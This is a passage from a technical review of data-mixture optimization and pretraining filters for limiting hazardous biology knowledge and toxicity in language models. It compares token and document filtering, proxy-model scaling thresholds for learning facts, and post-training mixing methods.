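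Chen, Miao and colleagues ask for consistent text within each domain and enough difference between domains. A hazard target also requires domains to differ in their ratio of hazardous to useful text, and nobody designed the 24 topics to differ in this way.

Optimizing for general performance tends to raise the shares of science and health text. The mixture that *Organize the Web* predicts for MMLU increases Science & Technology most, followed by History and Health. The optimized web mixture in *Olmo 3* (2025) strongly favors science and engineering topics, and the one in *QuaDMix* (2025) greatly increases health and science. When Peng and colleagues raised health text to 30% of a 1.3-billion-parameter model's continued training, its average score rose by 0.79. A safety target would therefore conflict with the main objective in the topics most likely to contain hazardous text.

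Classifying pages by format as well as topic would help somewhat. *Organize the Web* also defines 24 formats, such as academic writing and news articles, and format is nearly independent of topic. Detailed laboratory methods are probably more common in academic papers about health than in health news, so topic and format together should separate hazards better than topic alone. But the developers thought a search over all 576 pairs would take too much compute and be too sensitive to noise, so they optimized topics and formats separately and multiplied the two shares to get each pair's weight. Under this method, halving academic writing about health also means cutting other health text, other academic writing, or both.

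Topic labels are uncertain, partly because many pages belong to several topics. The topic Peng and colleagues assigned to a document matched GPT-4o's first choice only 57% of the time, although it was among its top three 81% of the time.

### What finer filtering achieves

Rathi and Radford tested how much the precision of filtering matters. They couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so, like Glarou and Jaggi, they removed medicine and tried to keep biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and compared ordinary training with three kinds of filtering. Document filtering deleted every page that a classifier judged medical. Loss masking left medical tokens on the page but didn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model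 never saw them.

Labels for single tokens are hard to obtain, so Rathi and Radford created them with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole corpus.

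To compare token filtering with document filtering at equal suppression, researchers varied the thresholds so that filtering removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. When both methods gave the same loss on medical papers, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology papers.

Medical text is spread across most documents, which explains the difference. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and missed medical passages in other documents. Any domain built from whole documents has the same problem, however well the optimizer weights it.

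Rathi and Radford expressed the effect as a compute slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, token removal caused a slowdown by a factor of over 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Both methods were more effective in larger models.

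The figure of 7,000 is probably imprecise. Rathi and Radford scaled parameters and training data together, so compute grew with the square of model size, and their largest model used roughly 900 times the compute of their 61-million-parameter one. An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in that range, so estimating its loss means extending the measured curve. Token filtering's advantage over document filtering is still clear in other tests. On two medical exams, models trained on filtered data scored near chance. They showed no noticeable loss on general subjects, though token filtering slightly reduced performance on biology. In free answers to health questions, token filtering made correct responses ten to twenty times rarer (the paper gives both figures), while document filtering had a milder effect.

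Token removal also resisted tampering best. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens of medical text as undoing RMU, the method that disrupts a finished model's representation of a subject. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many as undoing RMU.

Filtering might leave a model unable to recognize the dangerous questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer others normally. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and didn't noticeably refuse more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think refusal is easy to learn after token removal because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. However,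 token-filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removes two subjects may be unable to teach the model to treat them differently.

Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a schedule that lowers a hazardous domain's share only in the later stages would lose most of the benefit. Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier detects text about medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. Some text that improves a model's medical ability may contain no obvious medical content, and catching such text is the best reason to keep an optimizer in the process.

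### Splitting topics by hazard score

The obvious fix is to score every document with a hazard classifier, split each topic into bins by score, and let the optimizer weight the bins as separate domains. Health, for example, might become four domains, from clearly harmless to probably hazardous. *Olmo 3* is a close precedent, but it uses quality instead of hazard. It sorts web text into quality buckets and sets how often training repeats text from each bucket, separately for each of the 24 topics.

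More bins require more proxy runs. The table applies Olmix's rule of $3(m+1)$ runs for $m$ domains and compares the proxy runs' compute with that of training a 1-billion-parameter target model on 100 billion tokens.

| Division of the web text | Domains | Proxy runs | Share of target's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 topics | 24 | 75 | 7% |
| Four bins in Health and in Science & Technology | 30 | 93 | 8% |
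| Four bins in every topic | 96 | 291 | 26% |
| All pairs of topic and format | 576 | 1,731 | 156% |

The compute is manageable for a large developer. For a 7-billion-parameter target model trained on 6 trillion tokens, 291 runs would use less than 0.1% of the target's compute. Thirty runs would be enough if the developer split only Health and Science & Technology and froze the ratios among the other 22 topics as Chen, Murray and colleagues do. But with those ratios frozen, the optimizer can't adjust which of the 22 topics replace the removed text.

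A more serious concern is whether the regression still works with many more domains. Chen, Murray and colleagues established their rule with up to 24 domains. *LinMix* reports a test with 288 topic-format pairs, for which the rule would call for 867 runs. Even with 1,024 runs, and mixtures sampled as usual around the natural proportions, no surrogate achieved a rank correlation above 0.39 between predicted and actual scores. The sampled mixtures were too similar to show what each domain contributed.

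*LinMix* solves this by making the mixtures more extreme. For each proxy model, it puts the domains in random order and fills each to its limit until the token budget runs out, so nearly every domain is either at its limit or absent. The next proxy uses the reverse order. With this design, even a linear surrogate fitted well at 288 domains, and half as many runs gave a better fit than the full set of runs with ordinary mixtures.

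The effects of hazard bins are also hard to measure because the important bins are tiny. Suppose the highest-scoring bin in a 200-billion-token corpus has 100 million tokens, or 0.05%. By the formula in the previous section's example, removing it would raise hazard loss by about 0.0013 bits per byte, less than the 0.003 assumed there for random variation between runs. *LinMix* drops the smaller half of the 576 pairs because near-empty domains add noise, but a developer looking for hazardous text can't drop the bins that contain it.

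The developer can instead give the bin a larger share in some proxies. A 2% share of a 3-billion-token proxy is only 60 million tokens, so no text needs repeating, and the difference between a 2% share and none would be about 0.054 in the same example. The developer would have to lift the usual limit on each domain's share during the search. *LinMix* caps each domain at about six times its natural share, which would hold this bin to 0.3% and the difference to about 0.008. The limit matters little for a hazardous bin because the final mixture will use less of it, and Olmix's best results also came from an unrestricted swarm.

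In the final mixture, repetition limits apply mainly to the replacement text. Splitting a domain of 5 billion tokens into four equal bins leaves the total limit unchanged, but each bin can supply only a quarter of it. If the cleanest bin reaches its limit, the optimizer has to take more text from the next cleanest bin or from outside biology.

Classifier errors also limit the method. For example, a topic might have 100,000 documents, of which 500 are hazardous. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce a high bin of 5,425 documents, only 8% of them hazardous, and a low bin that still contains 50 hazardous documents. Dropping the high bin would discard 4,975 harmless documents, and no weight could remove the other 50 hazardous ones without shrinking the whole topic. The optimizer can correct for a misleading score on an entire bin, for example by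 keeping a high-scoring bin that turns out to teach the proxy models nothing dangerous, but it can't correct misclassified documents within a bin.

Rathi and Radford found that a few more random labeling errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text could compensate, because larger models relearned the benign material from what remained, but the more aggressive filters worsened performance in all areas. Their token classifiers improved on the weak labels they were trained on, but their document classifiers did not. Bins built from document scores may therefore depend heavily on good labels.

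### The case for a plain filter

If a classifier can find the hazardous text, the developer could try several filtering thresholds, train a model at each, and keep the model that best balances safety and usefulness. This takes a few training runs and no surrogate model. The Deep Ignorance filters worked well with even less tuning.

The mathematics of mixing supports this objection. In *LinMix*, the optimal mixture uses the most valuable domains up to their limits and excludes the rest, except for at most one domain that it uses partially. Adding a minimum hazard loss allows at most one more partially used domain. If each document can be used only once, the optimal mixture therefore keeps all or none of almost every bin, as a filter would. Diminishing returns also favor dropping a hazardous bin completely over halving it.

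The optimizer could still choose a better set of bins to drop than one threshold would. In a linear model, let $v_j$ be what a unit share of bin $j$ adds to general performance, with ordinary biology included, and $h_j$ what it adds to hazardous knowledge. The best mixture keeps the bin when

$$h_j < \frac{v_j - \lambda}{\omega}$$

where $\lambda$ is the value of the text that would replace it and $\omega$ is the price of hazardous knowledge implied by the floor. Medical abstracts and advertisements for supplements might have the same hazard score, but the abstracts are worth more and deserve a more lenient threshold. A plain filter with one threshold ignores both the value of the text and the value of its replacement. Trying every combination by hand is impractical, since five possible thresholds in each of 24 topics give about $6 \times 10^{16}$ combinations.

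Research on quality filters suggests that setting thresholds jointly can matter. *Organize the Web* tested two such filters on 1-billion-parameter models. It used an optimized mixture to set the number of tokens from each domain, then used the filter to select the best documents from each domain, so that each domain had its own threshold.

| Average accuracy on nine tasks (%) | Filter alone | Filter with optimized mixture |
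|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| DCLM-fasttext filter | 55.1 | 56.1 |

The unfiltered corpus gave 51.6%. Compared with that baseline, FineWeb-Edu's filter alone lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, by 1.5 points, while the mixture raised it by 5 points. *QuaDMix* uses proxy runs to tune the filter and the mixture together, and reports better results than methods that adjust only one of them.

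Domain weights alone are likely to be a poor substitute for a hazard filter. *Organize the Web* measured the mix of topics and formats that each of two quality filters kept, then drew random documents in the same proportions. This recovered 84% of the average gain from the FineWeb-Edu filter but only 35% of the gain from DCLM-fasttext, which apparently depended more on choosing the right documents within each domain. Hazard filtering is probably more like DCLM-fasttext, because dangerous documents are a small minority in any broad topic.

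### A comparison that would decide it

A fair test would use the same corpus, classifier and token budget for every method, and give each the same total compute, including the cost of its proxies. Besides the unfiltered mixture $p_0$, it needs four kinds of training data:

| Approach | Hazardous text | Remaining text |
|---|---|---|
| Topic weights only | reduced through the 24 topic weights | weighted in the same optimization |
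| Plain filter | one threshold for all topics | kept in the proportions of $p_0$ |
| Filter, then mix | one threshold for all topics | reweighted for general performance |
| Joint optimization | hazard-score bins under a floor on hazard loss | weighted in the same optimization |

The developer would repeat each approach at several strengths and compare hazard loss among models with equal general and biology loss. The hazard questions should come from sources not used to train the classifier, or the filters would have an unfair advantage. Medicine would be a sensible first subject because Rathi and Radford's smaller models already showed clear effects there.

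Comparing the plain filter with filtering followed by mixing measures the value of better replacement text, which an ordinary capability optimizer can supply without a safety objective. To show that the hazard target itself helps, joint optimization would have to outperform filtering followed by mixing. Its advantage will probably be small if the classifier is accurate and hazardous text is confined to a few topics. It should be larger where the classifier confuses dangerous biology with valuable medical text, or where harmless-looking documents contribute to the hazard, provided that enough of them fall into the same bins for the surrogate to detect their effect.

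## Whether small runs predict what large models will know

Mixture optimizers use the scores of small models to choose the data-mixture weights for a large one. This works well enough to be useful for average performance on ordinary tasks, but rare facts are harder. In controlled experiments, small models learned none of the facts that larger models memorized from the same text. Small proxy models could therefore make a hazardous domain look harmless when the large model would learn a great deal from it.

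### How well rankings carry over

To find out how small a proxy can be, Chen, Murray and colleagues trained a proxy and a 1-billion-parameter model on each of many mixtures, then compared how the two sizes ranked the mixtures by average bits per byte. The rank correlation was 0.896 for proxies with 30 million parameters and 0.73 for proxies with 1 million. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the larger proxy puts about 86% of pairs of mixtures in the right order and the smaller one about 77%, compared with 50% by chance.

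Small differences between mixtures can still fail to carry over from small models to large ones. Chen, Murray and colleagues compared fitting a separate function for each family of tasks (math, code and question answering) with fitting a single function to the overall average. The separate functions gave more accurate predictions and did better in tests on 30-million-parameter models. At 1 billion parameters, however, the mixture chosen with them scored 0.777 bits per byte, slightly worse than the 0.774 achieved with the single function. They attribute the reversal to noise in the step from proxy to target model.

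A correlation of 0.896 is encouraging for the general half of a safety objective but is weak evidence for the hazard half, because it describes an average over 52 tasks, in which errors on single tasks partly cancel, while a hazard metric covers one narrow subject. The largest target model in these comparisons had 1 billion parameters. A floor on hazard loss also depends on the size of the differences between mixtures, not just their order. A 30-million-parameter model does badly on virology questions whatever it trains on, so the developer has to assume that the difference between two mixtures stays about the same as models grow, but it increased in the filtering experiments on medical text and viral proteins.

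### A threshold for learning facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, counted how many facts a model learns as the share of training text containing those facts changes. They invented hundreds of thousands of people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and put these facts into short biographies with varied wording. They mixed the biographies into educational web pages and trained models from scratch on the result.

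To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "'s birthplace is", and counted its completion as correct only if it matched the answer exactly. Every fact was random, so the model couldn't work out an answer from anything else it had read. Guessing gave an accuracy of 0.44%.

| Biographies' share of training tokens | Recall, 70 million parameters, 320,000 biographies (%) | Recall, 410 million parameters, 1.28 million biographies (%) |
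|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | not tested |
| 0.30 | 7.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | 27.5 | not tested |
| 0.40 | 40.4 | about 80 |
| 0.45 | 58.1 | not tested |

All these runs used 32 billion tokens. The smaller model's figures are averages over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 3.1 points, so the rise is far too large to be noise. The larger model went from guessing to recalling most of its biographies when their share rose from 0.3 to 0.4.

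The two columns don't compare model sizes fairly. The larger model had four times as many biographies to learn, so each one appeared a quarter as often at any given share. Counting how often a biography appears per billion training tokens is more informative. The smaller model had learned almost nothing at 7.8 appearances per billion tokens (a share of 0.25), while the larger one recalled about 80% of its biographies at 3.1 (a share of 0.4).

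Gu and colleagues also varied only the model size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using the same 320,000 biographies. At each of four shares of biographies in the mixture, recall stayed near zero up to a critical size and then climbed quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was smaller when the share was larger. This comparison matters most for a swarm because the proxy and the target use the same mixture but differ in size. Recall jumped similarly as the share increased in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which were trained with much smaller sets of biographies.

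Training a proxy for longer helps little. At a share of 0.2, the researchers extended the 70-million-parameter model's training to 512 billion tokens. The run included each biography about 3,000 times, but recall was still near zero. At 0.25, reaching 40% recall took more than twice as many steps as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the larger shares.

The jump also appeared in the validation loss, which measures partial progress, so strict scoring doesn't explain it. Bits per byte on hazardous answers also measures partial progress, so using it instead of accuracy may not remove the threshold.

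### The knapsack explanation

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model can store only a limited amount of information, so it reaches the lowest loss by storing whatever reduces the loss most per bit. General patterns in web text come first because they help with many predictions. A rarely seen biography is worth storing only once the remaining web patterns would reduce the loss less per bit than the biography would.

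Suppose biographies make up a share $r$ of the training text, and each fact has frequency $q$ within them. One bit spent on biographies then lowers the total loss by $rq$. For web text, they assume that loss falls with capacity $M$ according to a power law, $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, as it does in standard scaling laws. One more bit spent on web text lowers the total loss by $(1-r)\,A\alpha M^{-\alpha-1}$. Learning the biographies becomes worthwhile when

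$$rq > (1-r)\,A\alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

For small $r$, the critical share is therefore

$$r_{\text{crit}} \propto \frac{1}{q\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

The product $rq$ is a fact's frequency in the whole training mixture, so the lowest frequency at which a model learns the fact is proportional to $1/M^{\alpha+1}$. This critical frequency falls slightly faster than the model grows. The derivation assumes an ideally trained model and facts that have nothing in common with the web text.

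To check the exponent, they mixed in 10,000 biographies with widely varying frequencies, at a total share of only 1%, and found the frequency at which each model's recall dropped below 80%. The fitted exponent was 1.152, compared with the 1.283 their theory predicted from how the loss on web text fell with model size. Because the thresholds also appear at a 1% share, they aren't limited to mixtures with 30% or 40% biographies, and they depend on how often each fact appears.

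The main experiments give a similar exponent. The 70-million-parameter model recalled 87% of its biographies at a share of 0.8, or 25 appearances per billion tokens. The 410-million-parameter model needed 3.1 appearances per billion tokens to recall about 80%. The ratio is about eight, close to the 7.7 predicted by the fitted exponent. The true ratio could be lower, since the smaller model might have reached 80% with fewer appearances.

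### What a proxy could miss

In the earlier example, the most hazardous text makes up 0.05% of a 200-billion-token corpus, and the developer raises its share to 2% in some of the proxies. One hazardous fact appears 1,000 times in the corpus, or 5 times per billion tokens. Another appears 100 times, or 0.5 times per billion. The table is based on the 410-million-parameter model's figure of 3.1, extended to other model sizes with the exponent of 1.152.

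| Model | Appearances needed per billion tokens | Fact appearing 1,000 times | Fact appearing 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-million-parameter proxy, natural share | about 64 | not learned | not learned |
| The same proxy, share raised to 2% | about 64 | learned (200 per billion) | not learned (20 per billion) |
| 1-billion-parameter target, natural share | about 1.1 | learned | not learned |
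| 7-billion-parameter target, natural share | about 0.12 | learned | learned |

These numbers are rough, because they come from random biographies and extrapolate to models well outside the range of the main experiments, but they show how a search could fail. If every proxy used the natural share, the proxies' scores on the hazardous questions would barely depend on the hazardous domain, and the surrogate would give it a coefficient near zero. The safety objective would then not lead the optimizer to cut the domain, and the optimizer would increase it if the text helped with general tasks. A 7-billion-parameter target trained on the resulting mixture would learn both facts.

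Raising a domain's share in some proxies helps only with the more common fact. To put a 30-million-parameter proxy in the same position as a 7-billion-parameter target, the developer would have to multiply the share by roughly 500 to 1,100, depending on which of the two exponents is right. A domain that starts at 0.05% would then make up at least a quarter of the proxy's training text.

Thresholds also don't fit the log-linear surrogate. Added text has no effect until its share of the mixture reaches the threshold, but the surrogate predicts the largest effect when the share is small.

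The threshold could sometimes help the developer. The 410-million-parameter model lost nearly all its recall when the biographies' share fell by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.3. If hazardous facts were barely common enough for the target model to learn, a modest cut would keep it from learning them, and the gain would be much larger than expected from a smooth curve. But a real corpus contains facts of every frequency. Halving a domain's share would mainly affect facts between one and two times the critical frequency, and the model would still learn the more common ones.

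Deleting documents from a domain can even increase what a model learns from it if the domain keeps its share of the mixture. With biographies at a share of 0.2, the 410-million-parameter model answered 0.4% of the questions correctly. When Gu and colleagues discarded half the biographies and repeated the rest to keep the same share, it answered 37.5% correctly, because each remaining fact now appeared twice as often. When they discarded only 37.5% of the biographies, it answered 1.2% correctly. They proposed this as a way to teach models more, but it also means that a developer who filters half of a hazardous domain should lower the domain's weight as well, or the target model may learn the other half better.

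Dense text has a similar effect. In an experiment with real Wikipedia biographies, adding one-line summaries equal to 10% of the original tokens made the model learn four times as many facts, and adding 30% made it learn 20 times as many. A few tables or study guides in a hazardous domain could therefore matter more than the same number of tokens of ordinary text.

Many small proxies will also score at chance on a multiple-choice hazard test, so a surrogate fitted to their accuracy fits noise. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that experiments on models below the size at which a behavior emerges cannot reveal that behavior. Bits per byte still varies among such proxies, but the variation might reflect only how well they predict scientific writing in general. The developer can check by subtracting the score for the wrong answers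 from the score for the right one. If this difference doesn't change with the amount of hazardous text, the proxies provide no evidence about whether a larger model would learn the facts.

### Whether hazardous knowledge behaves like the biographies

Random biographies are a clean test because nothing else in the training data helps with them. But a model that has learned ordinary virology may need to store only a little more to answer a question about a dangerous virus, and it can sometimes reason its way to the answer. Both effects should lower the threshold and make it less sharp. Hazardous knowledge also varies in how often it appears. Some of what the WMDP-Bio questions test is in textbooks, while some may appear in only a handful of papers. Gu and colleagues expect less obvious jumps in mixed real data, because each piece of knowledge would have its own threshold.

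Results from medicine, a broader subject, support this caution. Glarou and Jaggi's filtering raised the loss on medical answers by similar amounts at every model size, so even their smallest model was large enough to show the effect. But the medical documents they removed made up a fifth of the tokens. A hazard metric measured on a small proxy will probably reflect knowledge of common biology but miss knowledge of rare facts, which is arguably more dangerous.

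Some evidence suggests that thresholds exist for real facts too. Gu and colleagues tested public models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata. They used visits to the matching Wikipedia pages as a proxy for how often a fact appears in training data. Larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the popularity needed for 60% accuracy fell with model size roughly as a power law, with a slope that differed between families.

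The same researchers used this relationship to estimate the size of GPT-4 from its answers and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. Setting a hazardous domain's weight from such an imprecise relationship would be hard. PopQA also can't show that recall jumps suddenly for any one fact, because its questions cover facts of many different frequencies.

Hazardous knowledge includes procedures as well as facts, and thresholds also appear when models learn procedures. Gu and colleagues added worked examples of calculating the slope of a line to a collection of mathematical web pages. Small models learned nothing from the examples until the collection's share of the training data passed a critical level. Above that level, a model could solve 60% of new problems after seeing fewer than 5% of the possible ones, so it had learned the method instead of memorizing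 answers. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with a laboratory protocol, which is much more complicated than a slope calculation.

### Rankings that depend on the learning rate

Even on general metrics, the ranking of mixtures can depend on the settings used to train the proxies. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually train every proxy with the same learning rate, then tune the rate for the full-size model. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* examines whether the proxies' ranking still holds after this tuning. Its experiments include more than 20,000 training runs and cover 23 versions of pretraining data, 10 of which are different mixtures of the Pile's domains.

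The ranking of datasets often didn't hold. In one example, a 125-million-parameter model did better on a standard web corpus than on a version with more duplicates removed, but a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the result. Across all 23 versions, the rankings from proxies trained at standard learning rates had a rank correlation below 0.75 with those from a larger, individually tuned model. Relying on these proxies could mean choosing data that gave a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best option.

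The explanation concerns what happens in a single step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, training on a dataset with loss $\ell$ changes the test loss $\ell_{\text{test}}$ by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{test}}\cdot\nabla \ell \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \ell^{\top} H\,\nabla \ell$$

The first term measures how well the gradient on the training data matches the gradient on the test data. The second term involves the curvature $H$ of the test loss, and its size depends on the model. This term grows with the square of the learning rate, so it can reverse the order of two datasets when steps are large.

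The proposed remedy is to train proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, so that the first term dominates. With small enough learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three types of proxy. A proof for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network, shows that a small enough learning rate preserves the ranking if the network is wide enough.

Chen, Murray and colleagues got their correlation of 0.896 at ordinary learning rates, but they compared mixtures drawn from a single web corpus and didn't tune the target model separately for each mixture. The two results are compatible. Proxies seem to rank mixtures of similar text well when everything else stays fixed, and less well when the data differ more or the final training settings change.

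Small runs are likely to predict a hazard metric less well than the overall figure suggests. At standard learning rates, the correlation was moderately high for the combined loss but near zero or negative for many individual domains and benchmarks. A score on dangerous biology is much more like one of those individual measures.

The low learning rate improved nearly all of them, but it might not help with rare facts. A proxy that barely changes at each step memorizes very little, so its hazard score would mostly reflect how closely the training text resembles the questions. That resemblance might reveal a hazardous domain before any proxy is large enough to learn from it, but it could also make harmless biology look dangerous. The experiments also did not repeat any text, whereas the biography models saw the same facts many times, so the low learning rate remains untested in the conditions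 where the thresholds appeared.

Training proxies at a nonstandard learning rate would also reduce the main saving from reusing an existing swarm, because a developer who trained the old proxies at the standard rate would have to train new ones.

### The best mixture changes with model size

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* builds on the knapsack idea. Two of its three authors also worked on the biography experiments. It treats the loss on each kind of text as a power law in the capacity that the model devotes to it, and works out how the total capacity $M$ would be divided to minimize the training loss. The result is approximately

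$$L(p, M) = C + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{K_i}{(t_i \cdot p)^{\alpha_i}\, M^{\beta_i}}$$

Each of the $k$ terms stands for an underlying type of content, such as factual recall, that is inferred during fitting. The quantity $t_i \cdot p$ is the amount of type $i$ in the mixture. The remaining constants are also fitted.

A small experiment motivated the approach. The researchers trained models of three sizes on a mixture of math and knowledge text. Going from the smallest model to the largest reduced the math loss 2.4 times as much as going from the smallest to the middle one, and the knowledge loss 4.3 times as much. Extra capacity therefore kept helping with knowledge for longer than with math as models grew.

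They then fitted the law to models with 12 to 150 million active parameters and used it to choose mixtures for a model with 1.2 billion. The law's mixture averaged 53.2% on a weighted set of benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for a mixture chosen on small models and applied unchanged. As model size increased, the predicted best share of knowledge text grew and the shares of math and code shrank.

This complicates a safety objective because the knowledge domain consists of textbooks, academic material and reference works, which are likely to contain advanced biology. If larger models do best with more of this text, optimizing for general performance will favor more of it as the target model grows, and a larger target can also learn rarer facts. A developer who uses small proxies to find the best general mixture would underestimate both effects. The comparison mixture $p_0$ should therefore come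 from a method that accounts for model size. Otherwise, the safety-optimized model might appear to match the baseline only because the baseline is weak.

The evidence is limited to mixture changes in the last 20 billion tokens of training, after ordinary pretraining, that raised or lowered each domain's share by just 20%. The researchers' formula can't describe the complete removal of a type of content, because the predicted loss becomes infinite as its share approaches zero. The formula also has no thresholds. Under a power law, the first bit of capacity used for any type of content reduces loss sharply, so even a tiny model would learn a little of everything. That is a reasonable approximation for averages over broad domains, but the biography experiments suggest it is wrong for individual hazardous facts.

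### What larger proxies would cost

A larger proxy has a lower threshold, so the obvious response is to use one. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, so Olmix's 75 proxy runs for 24 domains use

$$75 \times 6 \times (3 \times 10^{7}) \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \approx 4 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, or about 7% of the $6 \times 10^{20}$ for a target with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The larger proxies in the table train on 20 tokens per parameter, a common minimum for efficient training and a fifth of the ratio Olmix used.

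| 75 proxies | Compared with a 1-billion-parameter target on 100 billion tokens | Compared with a 7-billion-parameter target on 6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters, 3 billion tokens | 7% | 0.02% |
| 410 million parameters, 8.2 billion tokens | 2.5 times | 0.6% |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 15 times | 3.6% |

A swarm of 1-billion-parameter proxies makes no sense for the smaller target, because it would take as much compute as training 15 full models, and the developer could use that compute to test 15 mixtures directly. The swarm would take about 24,000 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or 125 days on a machine with eight of them, at the training speeds that Gu and colleagues report.

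For the larger target, 3.6% is a small overhead for a real improvement. By the biography experiments' power law, the rarest facts a 7-billion-parameter model learns are only about 9 to 12 times rarer than those a 1-billion-parameter model learns, so raising the hazardous domain's share tenfold in some of the proxies would roughly make up the difference. But the percentage is this low because the target trains on so much text, and it would be higher for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on less.

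The developer could also use small proxies for the general metric and larger ones only for the hazard metric. If the developer freezes the ratios among the other topics, optimizing three biology domains takes 15 runs. At 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens each, together these runs would use three times as much compute as training the smaller target model, but only 0.7% as much as training the larger one.

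Before doing any of this, the developer can test how the hazard metric changes with model size. König and colleagues stress that experiments on proxies alone can't establish whether their results hold at a larger scale. A minimal check is to train two models at each of three sizes (30 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters), one with the hazardous domain and one without it. With the training lengths in the table, the six runs together use about 47% as much compute as the smaller target and 0.1% as much as the larger one. If the difference in hazard loss is negligible at 30 million parameters and clear at 1 billion, the small swarm is unsuitable for the hazard metric, however well it ranks mixtures on other metrics.

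## Toxicity, refusal and harmlessness as optimization targets

A data mixture that makes a model safer at the end of pretraining may not keep it safer after post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In one experiment, the data that produced the least toxic model after pretraining produced the most toxic one after post-training. Automatic methods that balance safety against other goals exist, but the closest working examples operate in post-training.

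### Knowledge and behavior

Unlike hazardous knowledge, toxicity and refusal are properties of a model's behavior. Researchers measure toxicity by rating the text a model produces. They measure refusal by giving the model harmful requests, and often report the attack success rate, the share of those requests it complies with.

Behavior is an easier target than knowledge in one respect. A developer can write examples of polite refusals and train the model to predict them, so a lower loss on these examples is better, unlike with a hazard metric. But later training can easily change behavior, so measurements right after pretraining are less reliable for refusal than for knowledge.

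### Balancing harmlessness with other tasks

The closest precedent is *AutoMixAlign*, which uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The developer starts with one dataset of pairs for each task, such as helpfulness, coding or harmlessness, and trains a specialist model on each dataset. A single generalist model then trains on all the datasets with the objective

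$$\min_\theta\ \max_i\ \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{z \in D_i}\max\{L(\theta,z)-L(\theta_i,z),\ 0\}$$

Here $D_i$ is the dataset for task $i$, $L(\theta,z)$ is the generalist's loss on example $z$, and $L(\theta_i,z)$ is the specialist's. Their difference is an excess loss like the one in DoReMi, except that DoReMi compares the proxy with a single reference model trained on all the domains. Once the generalist does as well as the specialist on an example, that example stops affecting training.

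The method has two versions. The reweighting version draws equally from every dataset and multiplies each task's loss by a weight, which grows while the generalist lags behind the specialist. The resampling version uses the weights to decide how often to draw from each dataset, so it spends less compute on examples with little weight. In a test with ten tiny coding datasets and one large harmlessness dataset, reweighting drew one example in eleven from the harmlessness data, and at most 90% of the model's output was non-toxic. With resampling, the non-toxic share quickly reached almost 100%.

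The third experiment covers all three tasks, starting from Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model that has already learned to follow instructions.

| Method | Following instructions (IFEval) | Helpfulness (AlpacaEval) | Coding (MBPP) | Coding (HumanEval) | Non-toxic output (Toxigen) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.30 | 8.64 | 49.90 | 50.46 | 51.60 | 39.18 |
| Standard DPO on the pooled data | 38.63 | 11.32 | 50.00 | 54.88 | 99.91 | 50.95 |
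| Equal sampling from each dataset | 47.50 | 11.78 | 27.70 | 37.80 | 99.99 | 44.96 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 48.43 | 17.77 | 54.32 | 55.49 | 95.91 | 54.38 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 43.62 | 13.04 | 55.76 | 53.66 | 99.80 | 53.18 |

Both versions beat standard DPO on average. Reweighting improved the average by more than three points, but toxic output rose from 0.09% to 4.09%. A developer who cares about safety would probably prefer resampling despite its lower average, or set a separate limit on toxicity.

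The experiments also show that fixed mixing rules are unreliable. Equal sampling was six points worse than pooling here, but almost four points better in an earlier experiment with only helpfulness and harmlessness data. AutoMixAlign needs about as much training as two ordinary DPO runs, regardless of the number of tasks, because training all the specialists uses each example as often as training the generalist does. The experiments tested it only with DPO.

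### Learning a weight for every example

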